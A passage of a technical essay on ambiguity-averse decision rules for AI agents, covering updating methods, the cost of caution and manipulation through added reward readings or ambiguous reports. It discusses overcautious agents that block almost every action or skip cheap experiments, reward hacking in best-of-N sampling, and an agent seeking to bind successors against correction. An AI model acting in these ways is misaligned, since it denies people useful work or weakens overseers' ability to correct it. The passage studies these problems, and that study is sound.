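In their example, a yellow ball pays 10 if the agent first spends 3, and nothing otherwise. The agent then hears whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black. Paying and then choosing red is worth 6.67 − 3 = 3.67, while not paying and choosing black is worth 3.33, so the agent pays. If the price rises above 3.33, the agent keeps its money and plans to choose black. So when it hears that the ball isn't yellow, it bets on red if it has paid and on black if it hasn't, although any money spent is gone and the payment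 for yellow no longer matters.

Siniscalchi thinks the talk of sunk costs is partly rhetoric. We could set the price to zero and look at the two situations separately, and the agent would still bet differently in them. The cost only determines which situation it ends up in. But he dislikes the rule too, and gives an example of his own. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black and at most 30 are red. The agent will hear whether the ball is yellow and, if not, will bet on red or black for a prize of 1. If a yellow ball would have paid 1, planning to bet on red is optimal, and to carry out that plan the agent must throw away every candidate except the one with equal numbers of each colour. If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, it plans to bet on black and keeps them all. So the same news leaves it with no ambiguity in one case and plenty in the other. Siniscalchi objects that ambiguity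 is supposed to depend on what an agent knows, and a payment it has missed tells it nothing about the urn. (Nehring also lets rational choice depend on its context, but through the menu of options.)

The rule has even stranger results when the ambiguity is about the reward. Suppose the agent's candidates are all possible weightings of the smile and happiness readings, and it plans to toss a coin to choose between X and Y. If the coin lands heads, the agent must discard every weighting that gives the smile reading less than about 43%, or it will prefer D to X. If the coin lands tails, it must discard every weighting that gives the smile reading more than about 57%. So if a user then asked the agent what it thought its designer wanted, the answer would depend on how the coin landed.

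The rule doesn't help the agent find a plan either, because the agent needs the plan before it can update. An engineer who has the plan could store it and not update the candidates.

### Carrying forward the branches that didn't happen

The infra-Bayesian update reaches the same consistency without discarding candidates. When an ordinary agent learns that an event L has happened, it drops the cases where L is false. An infra-Bayesian agent drops them too, but first it works out, for each candidate, what its plan would have earned in those cases. It keeps that amount as a fixed number, called an offset. In the implementation by Aryal and colleagues, each candidate is a scaled probability distribution together with an offset. After L, an act a gets the score

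$$\min_{c}\Big\{P_c(L)\,E_c[u(a)\mid L]\;+\;P_c(\text{not }L)\,E_c[u(\text{plan})\mid \text{not }L]\Big\}$$

where the second term is the offset.

If the plan is "X on heads, Y on tails" and the coin lands heads, the offset is half of what Y would have been worth, which is −2 on the smile reading and 5 on the happiness reading.

| After heads | Smile reading | Happiness reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
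| Keep X | 5 − 2 = 3 | −2 + 5 = 3 | 3 |
| Switch to D | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | −1 |
| Switch to Y | −2 − 2 = −4 | 5 + 5 = 10 | −4 |

The agent keeps X. An agent that updated each candidate by Bayes' rule and no longer considered tails would compare −4 for X with 2 for D and switch to D.

Aryal and colleagues then rescale the scores so that an act certain to earn 0 gets a score of 0 and an act certain to earn 1 gets a score of 1. This changes X's score from 3 to 10 and D's from −1 to 2, and leaves the order unchanged. Their version requires nonnegative offsets, so we would first add 4 to every payoff, which doesn't change the order either. They note that the update never creates new extreme points in the candidate set, so the list the agent has to store doesn't grow as it learns.

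The offset makes no difference to an agent with a single prior, because it adds the same number to every act. With several candidate priors, the number can differ between them, which can change which prior is the worst.

This update keeps the agent to its plan even when a better one was available. Suppose the plan was to choose D whether the coin landed heads or tails. Both offsets are then 1, so after heads D scores 2 while X and Y each score −1. The agent sticks to D, even though using the coin to choose between X and Y would have been worth 3. To find the better plan, it has to compare whole policies at the start, as a resolute agent does.

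These two calculations also show how the agent escapes the money pump. Elga and Gustafsson assume Learning Elimination, the condition that an agent's preferences don't depend on states it has ruled out. After heads, X yields the same things in both calculations, and so does D. Yet the agent prefers X if it would have done Y on tails, and prefers D if it would have done D on tails. The agent therefore violates Learning Elimination, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

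With the four tickets, this agent doesn't pay the $15 to keep its heads ticket, which carries a $1 fee. It plans to keep that ticket if the results differ and swap it for the ticket on the procedure if they match, because the two tickets then pay the same and the swap saves the fee. The agent carries out this plan after either answer. The plan is worth $49.50 whatever the procedure's chance of working, and the agent gains 50 cents from the news.

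### Whether missed branches should count

Al-Najjar and Weinstein imagine confronting someone who knows the ball isn't yellow but whose choice still depends on what would have happened if it had been. They would reply that the payoff on yellow may have been a useful hedge beforehand, but learning that the ball isn't yellow makes that payoff irrelevant.

This is hard to answer if there is only one agent and one toss. Suppose the coin lands heads, the agent applies X, and the happiness reading is right. People end up miserable. The agent weighs their misery against a credit of 5 for the contentment that Y would have produced on tails, but nobody felt that contentment. Similarly, a doctor who had harmed a patient would have a poor excuse if they said that a coin might have led to a better treatment.

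The credit is easier to defend if the other branch actually happens somewhere else. If agents in 100 towns toss separate coins, about half of them will get tails, and the contentment in those towns is real. An agent that counts it is just considering the whole policy it is part of. The residents of a town that got heads may still object, but on grounds of fairness.

A designer choosing a program is in a similar position, even if the program will run only once. Before the toss, either branch could happen, and a program that ignores missed branches will predictably waste money on locks or refuse free information. The designer can therefore prefer the infra-Bayesian program without thinking that missed branches matter in themselves. But this argument assumes that the designer should judge the program by its worst case before the toss. A designer who wants the agent never to apply a treatment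 that might do serious harm, given what the agent knows when it acts, is judging by the worst case after the toss and will think the offset hides the danger.

### Matching the method to the agent

The methods give different results even in a simple case. The agent is offered a free toss between X and Y, which it can cancel, and it can buy a lock for 0.5. The alternative is D.

| How the agent handles later choices | What it does | Expected result on either reading |
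|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | Tosses, then cancels and takes D | 2 |
| Foresees them | Buys the lock and obeys the toss | 2.5 |
| Keeps its plan, whether by storing it, discarding candidates or using offsets | Obeys the toss | 3 |
| Widens its candidate set | Takes D without tossing | 2 |

A stored plan suits a machine with a short task and few possible observations, such as one that runs two known tests and then either acts or refers the case to a human. The designer can read the whole plan before the machine starts, and nobody has to interpret the machine's beliefs afterwards. Discarding candidates as well would add no benefit and would make the machine's reports about its own uncertainty unreliable.

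The infra-Bayesian update is the natural choice for a machine that learns over a long time and whose designer wants a guarantee about its total reward as judged from the start. It suits a large fleet of machines better than a single one, for the same reason that applied to the 100 towns. So far, Aryal and colleagues have run it only on small problems in which actions don't change what comes next.

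A rectangular set is the better choice when news arrives on a fixed schedule and each act must be defensible when the agent performs it. It is also the only method in the table that makes an agent with a random-number generator choose D from the outset, so it best fits the worry about misread rewards. Its drawbacks are that the set includes candidates nobody believes and that the agent gives up hedges.

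Foresight without commitment is a fallback for an agent that can't control later choices, for example because engineers will retrain it or a different system will take over. The agent is then right to treat its successor's choices as something to predict. If the agent could bind its successor, the designer should be wary of giving it a reason to look for ways to do so, since whatever stops the agent from changing course may also stop the people in charge from correcting it. Ignoring later choices is excusable only where mistakes do little harm.

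Every method that holds the agent to its first plan also holds it to its first model of the world, which it made when it knew least. This is harmless as long as the agent learns only things the plan allowed for. But if a human tells the agent about a third reading of its reward that was not among its candidates, the agent has no reason to keep a plan made without that reading. A resolute or infra-Bayesian agent should therefore keep its plan when it learns something the plan allowed for, and make a new plan when its designer changes the set of candidates.

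## Measuring what caution costs

Caution leads to a worse outcome whenever the agent takes the default action D and a bolder act would have done better, however well the agent plans. A designer should estimate this loss before making the agent averse to ambiguity.

### Value forgone

The obvious measure is *value forgone*. Pick a reference probability q, find the act with the highest expected value under q, and subtract the expected value of the act that maxmin chooses:

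$$F(q) = \max_a E_q[u(a)] - E_q[u(a_{\text{maxmin}})]$$

In the running example, treatment X is worth 10 on the smile reading and −4 on the happiness reading, treatment Y is worth the reverse, and D is worth 2 on both. Let q be the probability of the smile reading. If q is 0.5, X and Y each have an expected value of 3, so an agent that chooses D forgoes 1. If q is 0.9, X has an expected value of 8.6 and the agent forgoes 6.6.

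The designer adopted maxmin because no value of q seemed justified, but calculating that caution leads to a loss of 6.6 requires choosing a value of q. Someone who prefers 0.5 will calculate only a small loss from the same caution.

The designer can avoid this problem by reporting the value forgone over a range of q. It is between 1 and 2.4 for q between 0.4 and 0.6, and between 1 and 8 over every possible q. So the value forgone with D is at least 1 whichever prior is right. The designer could also report worst-case regret, which the minimax-regret rule minimizes. Calculating it requires no prior, and for D it is 8.

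Value forgone can never be negative, so it can't measure any benefit from caution. It is fairer to compare D with the choice of the agent the designer would otherwise have used. If ordinary training would have produced an agent certain of the smile reading, that agent would choose X. D is worth 14q − 6 less than X, so D is the better choice if q is below about 0.43. Experimenters can usually make this comparison, because they know the true reward and can score both agents on it.

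### How the cost grows

Suppose the agent treats every weight from 0.5 − w to 0.5 + w as a candidate for the smile reading. X and Y each have a worst value of 3 − 14w, so D has the highest worst value once w exceeds about 0.07. The improvement X and Y need on both readings to match D grows with w, from 0.4 when w is 0.1 to 6 when w is 0.5.

Adding separate candidates can stop the agent from doing almost anything. Suppose each candidate has a 5% chance of wrongly marking any harmless act as harmful, independently of the others. With 20 candidates, a harmless act passes all of them 36% of the time, so an agent with ten useful acts can nearly always find one to perform. With 100 candidates, an act passes 0.6% of the time, and the agent has only about a 6% chance of finding any alternative to D. Real candidates share many mistakes, so the decline should be slower, but Bengio and colleagues' guardrail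 did block nearly every action when its set of candidates was large enough.

Caution can also keep the agent ignorant. Suppose a robot has to repair 100 pumps. The usual method fixes half of them, and a new method fixes either 30% or 70%, but the robot doesn't know which. It could try the new method on 11 pumps and keep using it if it fixes at least six.

| Plan | Pumps fixed if the new method fixes 70% | Pumps fixed if it fixes 30% |
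|---|---|---|
| Use only the usual method | 50 | 50 |
| Try the new method on 11 pumps first | 68.6 | 46.4 |

A maxmin robot never tries the new method, even if it plans for all 100 pumps at once, because every trial lowers its worst-case total. It therefore never gets the evidence that would shrink its candidate set. An expected-utility robot would prefer the trial if it gave the better case a probability above about 16%. A minimax-regret robot would also prefer the trial, because its largest shortfall would be 3.6 pumps with the trial and 20 without it. Cohen and Hutter's agent partly avoids the problem because its mentor can experiment.

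### Sunstein's objections to maximin

Caution has similar drawbacks for regulators who don't know the odds that a new technology will cause a disaster. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) considers four objections to the rule that regulators should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

The first objection is that the rule is convincing only in trivial cases. The philosopher John Rawls thought it suited people who have no reliable probabilities, care little for gains above what the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the alternatives. Few people would reject the rule under those conditions. Anyone would pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe, but real precautions cost much more. The objection applies to our agent, because X and Y each offer 8 more than D on one reading and 6 less on the other. An agent that chooses D gives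 up a possible large gain, so the example doesn't meet Rawls's condition that further gains matter little.

Some economists object that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this assumes there are probabilities to be averse to, but he accepts that the objection has some force when the probabilities have known limits. If a terrible outcome has a chance between 0.02% and 0.05%, a regulator who follows maximin and looks only at outcomes will still pay almost anything to prevent it. Maxmin expected utility avoids this problem because it gives the outcome a weight of at most 0.05%. But the problem recurs if the candidates are reward functions themselves, rather than probability distributions over them. An agent that guards against both readings of its reward then treats each one as if it were certain, however unlikely its designer thinks it is.

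Another objection is that Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist, since people's choices always imply some probabilities. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices imply probabilities too, but this doesn't show that the dogs have good grounds for them. Likewise, if a neural network assigns a 70% probability to the smile reading when its training data can't distinguish between the readings, the number doesn't show that the network has good grounds for it.

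The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say, for example, that a risk is between 1% and 5%, and they may then be able to decide without an exact figure. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it. Maxmin gives the same answer, so caution sacrifices nothing in that case. A machine judging whether a floor is slippery is in much the same position as the regulators, since it can collect frequencies. It has no such data on which extension of its reward the designer meant, so the objection is weaker for that question.

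He also points out that precautions compete for resources. A society facing 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on preventing a few of them and have nothing left for a very bad outcome with a 90% chance of happening. A machine could similarly use up its supervisors' attention by asking about unlikely misreadings, leaving them no time for likely ones.

Sunstein would sometimes accept maximin, depending on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what following the rule would give up. Suppose one option yields between −5 and 10 and another between −6 and 15. Under maximin we choose the first, which is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal. This test doesn't require probabilities, but we must be able to compare the sizes of the payoffs. A regulator counting dollars can usually do so, but for a machine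 the comparison again depends on the units the designer chose for each reward.

### A robot boat

*Feeling Optimistic?* (Beard, Butts and Gu, 2023) describes a planner with an adjustable attitude to ambiguity. At 0, the planner values each action by its worst case over a set of models, and at 1 by its best case. The planner was tested on a simulated boat with a broken rudder, which had to reach a goal on a 40-by-40 grid without hitting the reefs around the edge. The wind in each cell could shift at any time. The planner could draw only 500 samples from a simulator and almost never encountered the same situation twice, so its data always fitted several models.

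Over 500 trials, the worst-case setting earned less reward than moderate settings. The most optimistic setting also did poorly, because it took too many risks. Moderate settings beat a standard planner that ignores ambiguity by about 10%, but the standard planner looked only 25 steps ahead instead of 50, which may explain some of the gap. The standard planner and the worst-case setting both avoided the reefs almost completely, so the worst-case setting gave up reward for little or no extra safety. Another robust planner often got stuck in the reefs.

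In a separate demonstration, an agent with the worst-case setting sometimes had to look 100 steps ahead to find a distant goal. Agents with more optimistic settings found the goal while looking 10 steps ahead, because they moved towards unfamiliar areas and learned about them. This is an older result about one small task, but the ambiguity came from a shortage of samples, where one would expect exploration to help most.

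### Caution about unfamiliar answers

Caution has done better where an agent chooses from a long list using a score it can't fully trust. In "best-of-N" sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question, and a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks one. As N grows, the system finds more answers that score well because of mistakes in the reward model. Exploiting such mistakes is called reward hacking.

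Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. When this network predicts badly, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so they subtracted a multiple of the prediction error from the answer's score. This amounts to using the lowest score in a range of possible scores that is wider for less familiar answers.

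The experiments used a small Llama model and values of N up to 512. The tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; MATH-500, which has harder problems; and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| How the system picks an answer | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
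|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at N = 512 by almost ten percentage points, but more caution wasn't always better. In a separate sweep, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% with a strong one, then fell to 79.8% when the researchers ignored the reward model. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward model worked best. Still, it is encouraging that the penalty helped on those tests at all, because the second network had learned only from GSM8K answers.

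In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer about hamsters and guinea pigs rose from 976th to first. Only the correct answer followed the required format, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

### Several reward models at once

Engineers can also train several reward models and treat them as the candidate set. They might average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are special cases or approximations of

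$$-\beta \ln E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where r is the score from a randomly chosen model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which engineers train a language model to score well on a reward model.) This is the same formula that came out of Hansen and Sargent's rule earlier. A very large β gives the average, and a very small one gives the lowest score.

Suppose eight of ten models score an answer 1 and two score it −1. The average is 0.6, the lowest score is −1, and the formula with β = 1 gives about 0.18. With β = 0.1, the disagreement penalty goes too far, lowering the answer's score below −2.5 although no model scored it below −1. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, but they cite a finding by Eisenstein and others that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the models are few or too similar. They explain that using only the lowest score discards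 everything else the models have learned.

A single pessimistic model can also help. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tuned a reward model to give low scores to the answers it would otherwise pick, while still fitting the human comparisons. On a task of summarising online posts, the chosen summaries then beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0%. They warn that too much pessimism makes the system reject good policies, and they argue that the usual penalty for straying from the training data rules out some of them.

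None of these methods can detect a mistake that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If the true quality of some answers were lower than we thought, and every model's error on them were higher by the same amount, the scores would be identical, so we can't use the scores to distinguish the two cases. The paper also shows that adding correlated models helps little. If the errors of ten equally accurate models have an average correlation of 0.5, averaging the models reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent models would.

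In the running example, suppose the designer trains ten reward models, and all of them learn to count smiles. Every model gives X a score of 10, so its lowest score is 10 and the agent chooses X. The ensemble protects the designer only if at least one model has learned the happiness reading.

### Mazes and minimax regret

Designers can apply a worst-case rule to the choice of training situations instead of to the agent's actions. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner earned almost as much reward in training as going to the cheese. The agent could therefore learn the wrong goal, much as the CoinRun agents did.

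With randomly chosen mazes, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them. Another method used an adversary to look for mazes where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score. The cheese in these mazes tended to be away from the corner, so the mouse got more practice on such mazes. Every version of this method taught the right goal when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of mazes. The strongest version still worked well at one in 100,000, but it needed the best possible score for each maze. In a harder task with keys and chests, where that score was estimated from past attempts, the same method did worse than ordinary training.

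Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a maximin version, in which the adversary searched for mazes where the mouse scored lowest. In most runs, about 80% of the mazes it stored were impossible because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with 18% of ordinary mazes. The mouse learned little and did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. An impossible maze has the lowest possible value but no regret, because no agent could have done better.

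This is good evidence for choosing training situations by regret rather than value, but weaker evidence about an agent that doesn't know what its reward means. The researchers had a correct reward for every maze, including those that separated the two goals, and the trained mouse was no more cautious than any other. If nobody can say which treatment deserves the reward, an adversary can find situations where X and Y differ but can't teach the agent which to choose.

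### When caution raises true reward

Caution tends to help when an agent searches through many options using a flawed score. The highest of 512 scores is likely to be an overestimate, and marking down answers the agent is unsure about corrects for this. But the agent has to be unsure about the answers it scores wrongly. Penalising unfamiliar answers helped much less when Yu and colleagues used a randomly initialised network, rather than the reward model's own features, to measure unfamiliarity. The cautious choice also has to be reasonably good, as an ordinary answer to a school mathematics problem often is.

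When the bolder act is the right one, as in the trap bandit's mostly safe worlds, caution only lowers true reward. The same can happen when the agent rejects an experiment that would sacrifice little reward, or rules out an act because of a candidate hypothesis that nobody believes.

A Bayesian agent can be cautious in the useful way too. Suppose the quality of answers has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that both quality and scoring errors follow bell curves. A familiar answer scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange answer scores 3 with an error variance of 4. The expected quality of an answer with score s and error variance v is

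$$\frac{s}{1+v}$$

which is 1.6 for the familiar answer and 0.6 for the strange one. An expected-utility agent therefore picks the familiar answer. The best-of-N experiment compared caution with taking the reward model's scores at face value, so it shows that overconfidence is costly. It doesn't show that ambiguity aversion does better than a sensible prior.

### Ways to cut the cost

A designer can start by removing implausible candidates. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose defence of precaution Sunstein discusses, would apply maximin only to threats that pass some minimum test of realism. In the earlier calculation, cutting 100 candidates to 20 raises the chance that the agent can do something useful from 6% to almost 99%. But, as Sunstein notes, dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves a judgement about its probability. A cutoff also treats similar candidates very differently.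 With a cutoff of 1%, a candidate with a weight of 1.1% can rule out an act, while one with a weight of 0.9% is ignored.

The designer could also replace maxmin with a floor. Sunstein mentions experiments in which most people, asked to choose a rule for distributing goods, wanted the highest average that still left everyone with a decent minimum. An agent could similarly maximise expected value under a rough prior, but only among acts whose worst case is above a fixed level. With a floor of −5, it could choose X or Y, and with −3 it would have to choose D. This prevents serious harm without making the agent give up large gains for a slightly better worst case.

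Asking a human is often the easiest method. Even if asking lowers the payoff by 1 and the human is right only 90% of the time, following the answer is worth 7.6, against 2 for D. But a maxmin agent may not follow it. If its candidates include certainty in each reading, an answer that might be wrong can't rule out either one, so the agent loses 1 by asking and still chooses D. If its weights for the smile reading run only from 0.4 to 0.6, an answer of "happiness" lowers them to between about 7% and 14%. Y is then worth at least 8, so the agent chooses it. The designer therefore has to narrow the set, make the agent treat the answer as final, or make it keep to a plan of following the answer. The agent must also limit its questions, since a thousand a day at one minute each would take almost 17 hours.

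Finally, the designer can limit maxmin to acts that nobody can undo. The pump robot could then use expected utility and try the new method, because someone can repair a pump again. Suppose X and Y also have reversible effects that build up evenly over a year. If the agent tries Y for a month and a human then reviews the result, a mistake loses about 0.3 and eleven months of X add about 9.2, so the worst case is about 8.8, far better than D. The review is essential because the agent will see contented people with glum faces and still not know whether its designer would be pleased.

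To apply the limit, the agent must also recognise which acts are irreversible, and D may be one of them. A patient can get worse while the agent waits for an answer, and Sunstein points out that delay in regulating a pandemic can cost many lives. The designer therefore has to check whether people can recover from D before making it the safe choice.

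## Facing others who can create ambiguity

Someone who offers an agent a bet may know the odds, withhold them, and gain if the agent loses, which is a good reason for the agent to be wary of ambiguous bets. But people who know that an agent is averse to ambiguity can also create ambiguity to steer its choices.

### Bets from someone who may know more

Suppose the bookmaker who pays out on Ellsberg's three-colour urn also fills it. The urn holds 30 red balls, and he decides how many of the other 60 are black and how many are yellow. If the player must choose between betting on red and betting on black, the bookmaker can keep his payout low by putting in no black balls. If the choice is between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", he can do the same by putting in no yellow balls.

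Let s be the player's probability that the bookmaker has rigged the urn in this way. If he hasn't, the player expects as many black balls as yellow. Then

$$P(\text{black}) = \frac{1-s}{3}, \qquad P(\text{red or yellow}) = \frac{2-s}{3}$$

For any s above zero, these are lower than the known chances of 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". A player who maximises expected utility will therefore make the same choices as most people in Ellsberg's experiment. No single probability of black fits both choices, but for this player the probability now depends on which bets are on offer.

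Suspicion can't explain the choices if the bookmaker must fill one urn in advance and use it for both bets. If b is the share of black balls, a player who bets on red and then on "black or yellow" wins 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 bet on average. A player who bets on black and then on "red or yellow" wins b + (1 − b), which is also 1. The bookmaker can't make either strategy win less on average than the other, so a player who still strictly prefers red and then "black or yellow" is averse to ambiguity itself.

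A maxmin player and a suspicious player can even make opposite choices. Suppose a player holds a bet on yellow, and a casino employee who may know what is in the urn offers to change it to red as a favour. A maxmin player accepts, because red has a known chance of 1/3 and there might be no yellow balls. A suspicious player takes the offer as a sign that there are probably many yellow balls, and keeps the bet on yellow.

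A designer worried about cheats should therefore give the agent a model of who is making the offer and what they stand to gain. Such an agent is less cautious when nobody gains from its mistakes, while a maxmin agent is equally cautious either way.

### A rule of thumb for limited agents

Modelling everyone's motives takes time and knowledge that an agent may not have. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks the debate about ambiguity aversion mostly comes from confusing two meanings of "rational". In his view, a fully rational agent would have a single probability distribution and no aversion to ambiguity. But he thinks the aversion is a very useful rule of thumb for an agent with limited reasoning, particularly where agents who would profit from its losses may have designed part of its environment.

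He also thinks that limited agents can sensibly keep ranges of probabilities. Knowing that an event's probability is between 10% and 20% is enough for many decisions, and when it isn't, the agent can consider whether a sharper estimate is worth the effort.

Cotton-Barratt argues that a limited agent need not copy a fully rational one, even where it knows what that agent would do, and compares the case to a theorem about income tax. If everyone is rational and the government has perfect information, the best tax schedule has a marginal rate of zero at the very top. A real government that can't work out where the top should be may do better with a schedule without a zero rate, even though it knows this schedule can't be ideal.

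This is a reasonable defence of ambiguity aversion in machines, since all machines have limited powers. But a rule of thumb is most useful against people who haven't noticed it, because someone who has noticed it and can shape the agent's environment can exploit the rule.

### Simulated evolution

How well ambiguity-averse agents do also depends on whom they meet. In *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, Galeazzi and Rich (2025) placed 200 simulated agents on a grid of 400 squares, each with its own randomly generated decision problem and a set of probability distributions. Maxmin agents and agents that minimised their largest regret used the whole set, while each expected-utility agent used one distribution drawn at random from it.

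After every 50 rounds, the 10% of agents with the lowest total payoffs died. New agents replaced them, and the chance that a new agent was of a given type was proportional to the total payoff that type had earned. Galeazzi and Rich ran each version 100 times with three, five and seven available actions, for up to 500 generations.

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| One agent facing chance | A regret rule did best with three actions, expected utility with five or seven |
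| Random games between two agents | Expected utility did best overall, but maxmin and regret agents sometimes survived |
| Coordination games | Either maxmin or regret agents always took over, and quickly |

In a coordination game, each agent does best by choosing the same action as the other. In one example, two agents earn 11 if both choose the first option, 12 if both choose the second and 13 if both choose the third. An agent that chooses the second option earns at least 1 even if the other chooses differently, but it may earn nothing if it chooses the first or third. Maxmin agents therefore all choose the second option and earn 12 with each other. Expected-utility agents with different beliefs may fail to coordinate, and if they all expect the first option, they earn only 11.

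Different beliefs were only part of the problem. When the researchers gave all the expected-utility agents the same belief in each game, they still rarely survived, partly because they often coordinated on a worse outcome.

The comparison puts expected utility at a disadvantage by picking each agent's prior at random from a set, which a designer would be unlikely to do. An agent that used the middle of the set would be a fairer comparison. The maxmin agents also benefited from meeting others that followed the same or a similar rule, which could matter for a fleet of machines but not for a single machine among unfamiliar agents. No agent in the simulation could profit by widening the set of probabilities, so we can't tell from the results how these agents would cope with one that did.

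### Adding a reading to the list

Someone who can add a candidate to a maxmin agent's set can often decide what it does. Suppose an agent considers only the smile reading of its reward, on which treatment X is worth 10 and the default D is worth 2. It chooses X. Then someone points out that the designer might have meant happiness, and on that reading X is worth −4. If the agent adds the happiness reading to its set, X's worst case falls below D's, so it chooses D over X.

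That would be a useful warning if the designer meant happiness. But the agent would react the same way to a reading that had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, if X did badly under it. An expected-utility agent that gives the happiness reading probability h values X at 10 − 14h, so it switches to D only if h is above about 0.57. If it began with h at 1%, it would need evidence about 132 times as likely if the designer meant happiness as if the designer meant smiles.

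A company that sells a rival treatment could therefore block X by thinking up a reading on which X does harm. Machine-learning researchers have recently studied a similar abuse of systems that give no answer when their confidence is low. Whoever trains such a system can artificially lower its confidence for a chosen group of people. The system then turns those people away, which looks like ordinary caution.

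An added reading can also drive the agent off its default:

| Act | Smile reading | Happiness reading | Added reading | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Y | −4 | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| D | 2 | 2 | −5 | −5 |

Before the addition, the agent chose D. Now D has the lowest worst case, so the agent picks X or Y. Someone who wants the agent to pick X can invent a reading on which Y is also worth −5, which leaves X as the only act with a worst case of −4.

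An expected-utility agent with equal weights on the smile and happiness readings wouldn't choose D in the first place, so to compare it fairly with the maxmin agent, suppose D is worth 4 on both readings. The expected-utility agent then chooses D and switches away from it only if it gives the added reading a weight above one sixth, while the maxmin agent switches however small that weight is.

### Reports with no clear meaning

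People who can't add a reading can still send the agent messages that it doesn't know how to interpret. In *Ambiguous Persuasion*, Beauchêne, Li and Li (2018) imagine a drug company that wants a doctor to prescribe its brand instead of a generic. Suppose a drug is worth 10 to the doctor if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The brand always works but costs 4, while the generic is free and has a 20% chance of being ineffective. The generic is worth 8 on average and the brand is worth 6 after its cost, so the doctor prescribes the generic.

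The company can commission a study, but it must commit to a design before anyone knows the result. If the doctor maximises expected utility, the company's best design always gives an ineffective generic a bad report and gives an effective one a bad report 37.5% of the time, so half of all reports are bad. After a bad report, the generic has a 40% chance of being ineffective, which is just enough to make the brand as good a choice as the generic. If the doctor breaks this tie in the company's favour, the company gets half of the prescriptions.

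If the doctor is maxmin, the company can get every prescription. *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng 2020) describes one way to do this, using a politician and a voter. In the drug example, the company would pay for a perfect test that reports either "A" or "B", without anyone knowing which letter means that the generic works. If the doctor updates every candidate by Bayes' rule, then after either letter one candidate makes the generic certainly ineffective and another makes it certainly effective. The generic's worst-case value is therefore 0, so the doctor always prescribes the brand. The range widens just as it did when the agent heard whether a coin matched a medical result, but here the company has arranged it for profit.

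A doctor who keeps to a plan made in advance avoids the trap. Judged before the report arrives, always prescribing the generic is worth 8 whatever the letters mean, while always prescribing the brand is worth 6. Cheng proves that if both sides use maxmin and the receiver carries out its best advance plan, the sender gains nothing by using an ambiguous test instead of an ordinary one.

A rectangular candidate set also keeps an agent to its plans, but it doesn't protect the agent from ambiguous reports. The set includes a candidate on which the generic is ineffective whichever letter comes up, so the doctor plans from the start to prescribe the brand. *A Note on Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Persuasion* (2019) proves that the persuasion Beauchêne and colleagues described works on a dynamically consistent receiver with rectangular beliefs. A rectangular set was the best choice for an agent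 guarding against misreading its reward, so a designer may have to choose between that protection and protection from ambiguous reports.

Even an agent that keeps to its plan can be influenced by a sender who is less averse to ambiguity than it is. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a regulator who designs stress tests for banks and an investor who acts on the results. An informative test is worth 1.5 to each of them if the investor follows its recommendation, and an uninformative one is worth 0.5. If the investor knows the odds of each test being used, the regulator can use the informative one at most three quarters of the time, because otherwise a bad result would make the investor switch to harmful speculation. At that limit, each gets 1.25 on average.

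If the investor doesn't know the odds and is averse to ambiguity, it acts as though the uninformative test were more likely than it is. The regulator can then use the informative test more often without setting off the speculation. For example, if the regulator used that test 85% of the time, it and the investor would both average 1.35. Deliberate ambiguity therefore doesn't always harm the agent it is aimed at.

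Cheng and colleagues also prove that the sender can't gain in this way when the receiver has only two actions. So a machine that keeps to its plans and chooses only between acting and asking a human is safe from this kind of influence.

### Hidden prices and tests

In *The design of ambiguous mechanisms*, Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017) show that a seller who has committed to the rules of a sale can raise profits by hiding some of them from an ambiguity-averse buyer.

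For example, suppose a buyer values an object at a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, each equally likely, and only the buyer knows which. The best fixed price is about $50, which earns the seller $25.50 on average. Instead, the seller secretly blacklists one number and asks the buyer to state a value. The seller charges exactly the stated value, but a buyer who states the blacklisted number gets nothing.

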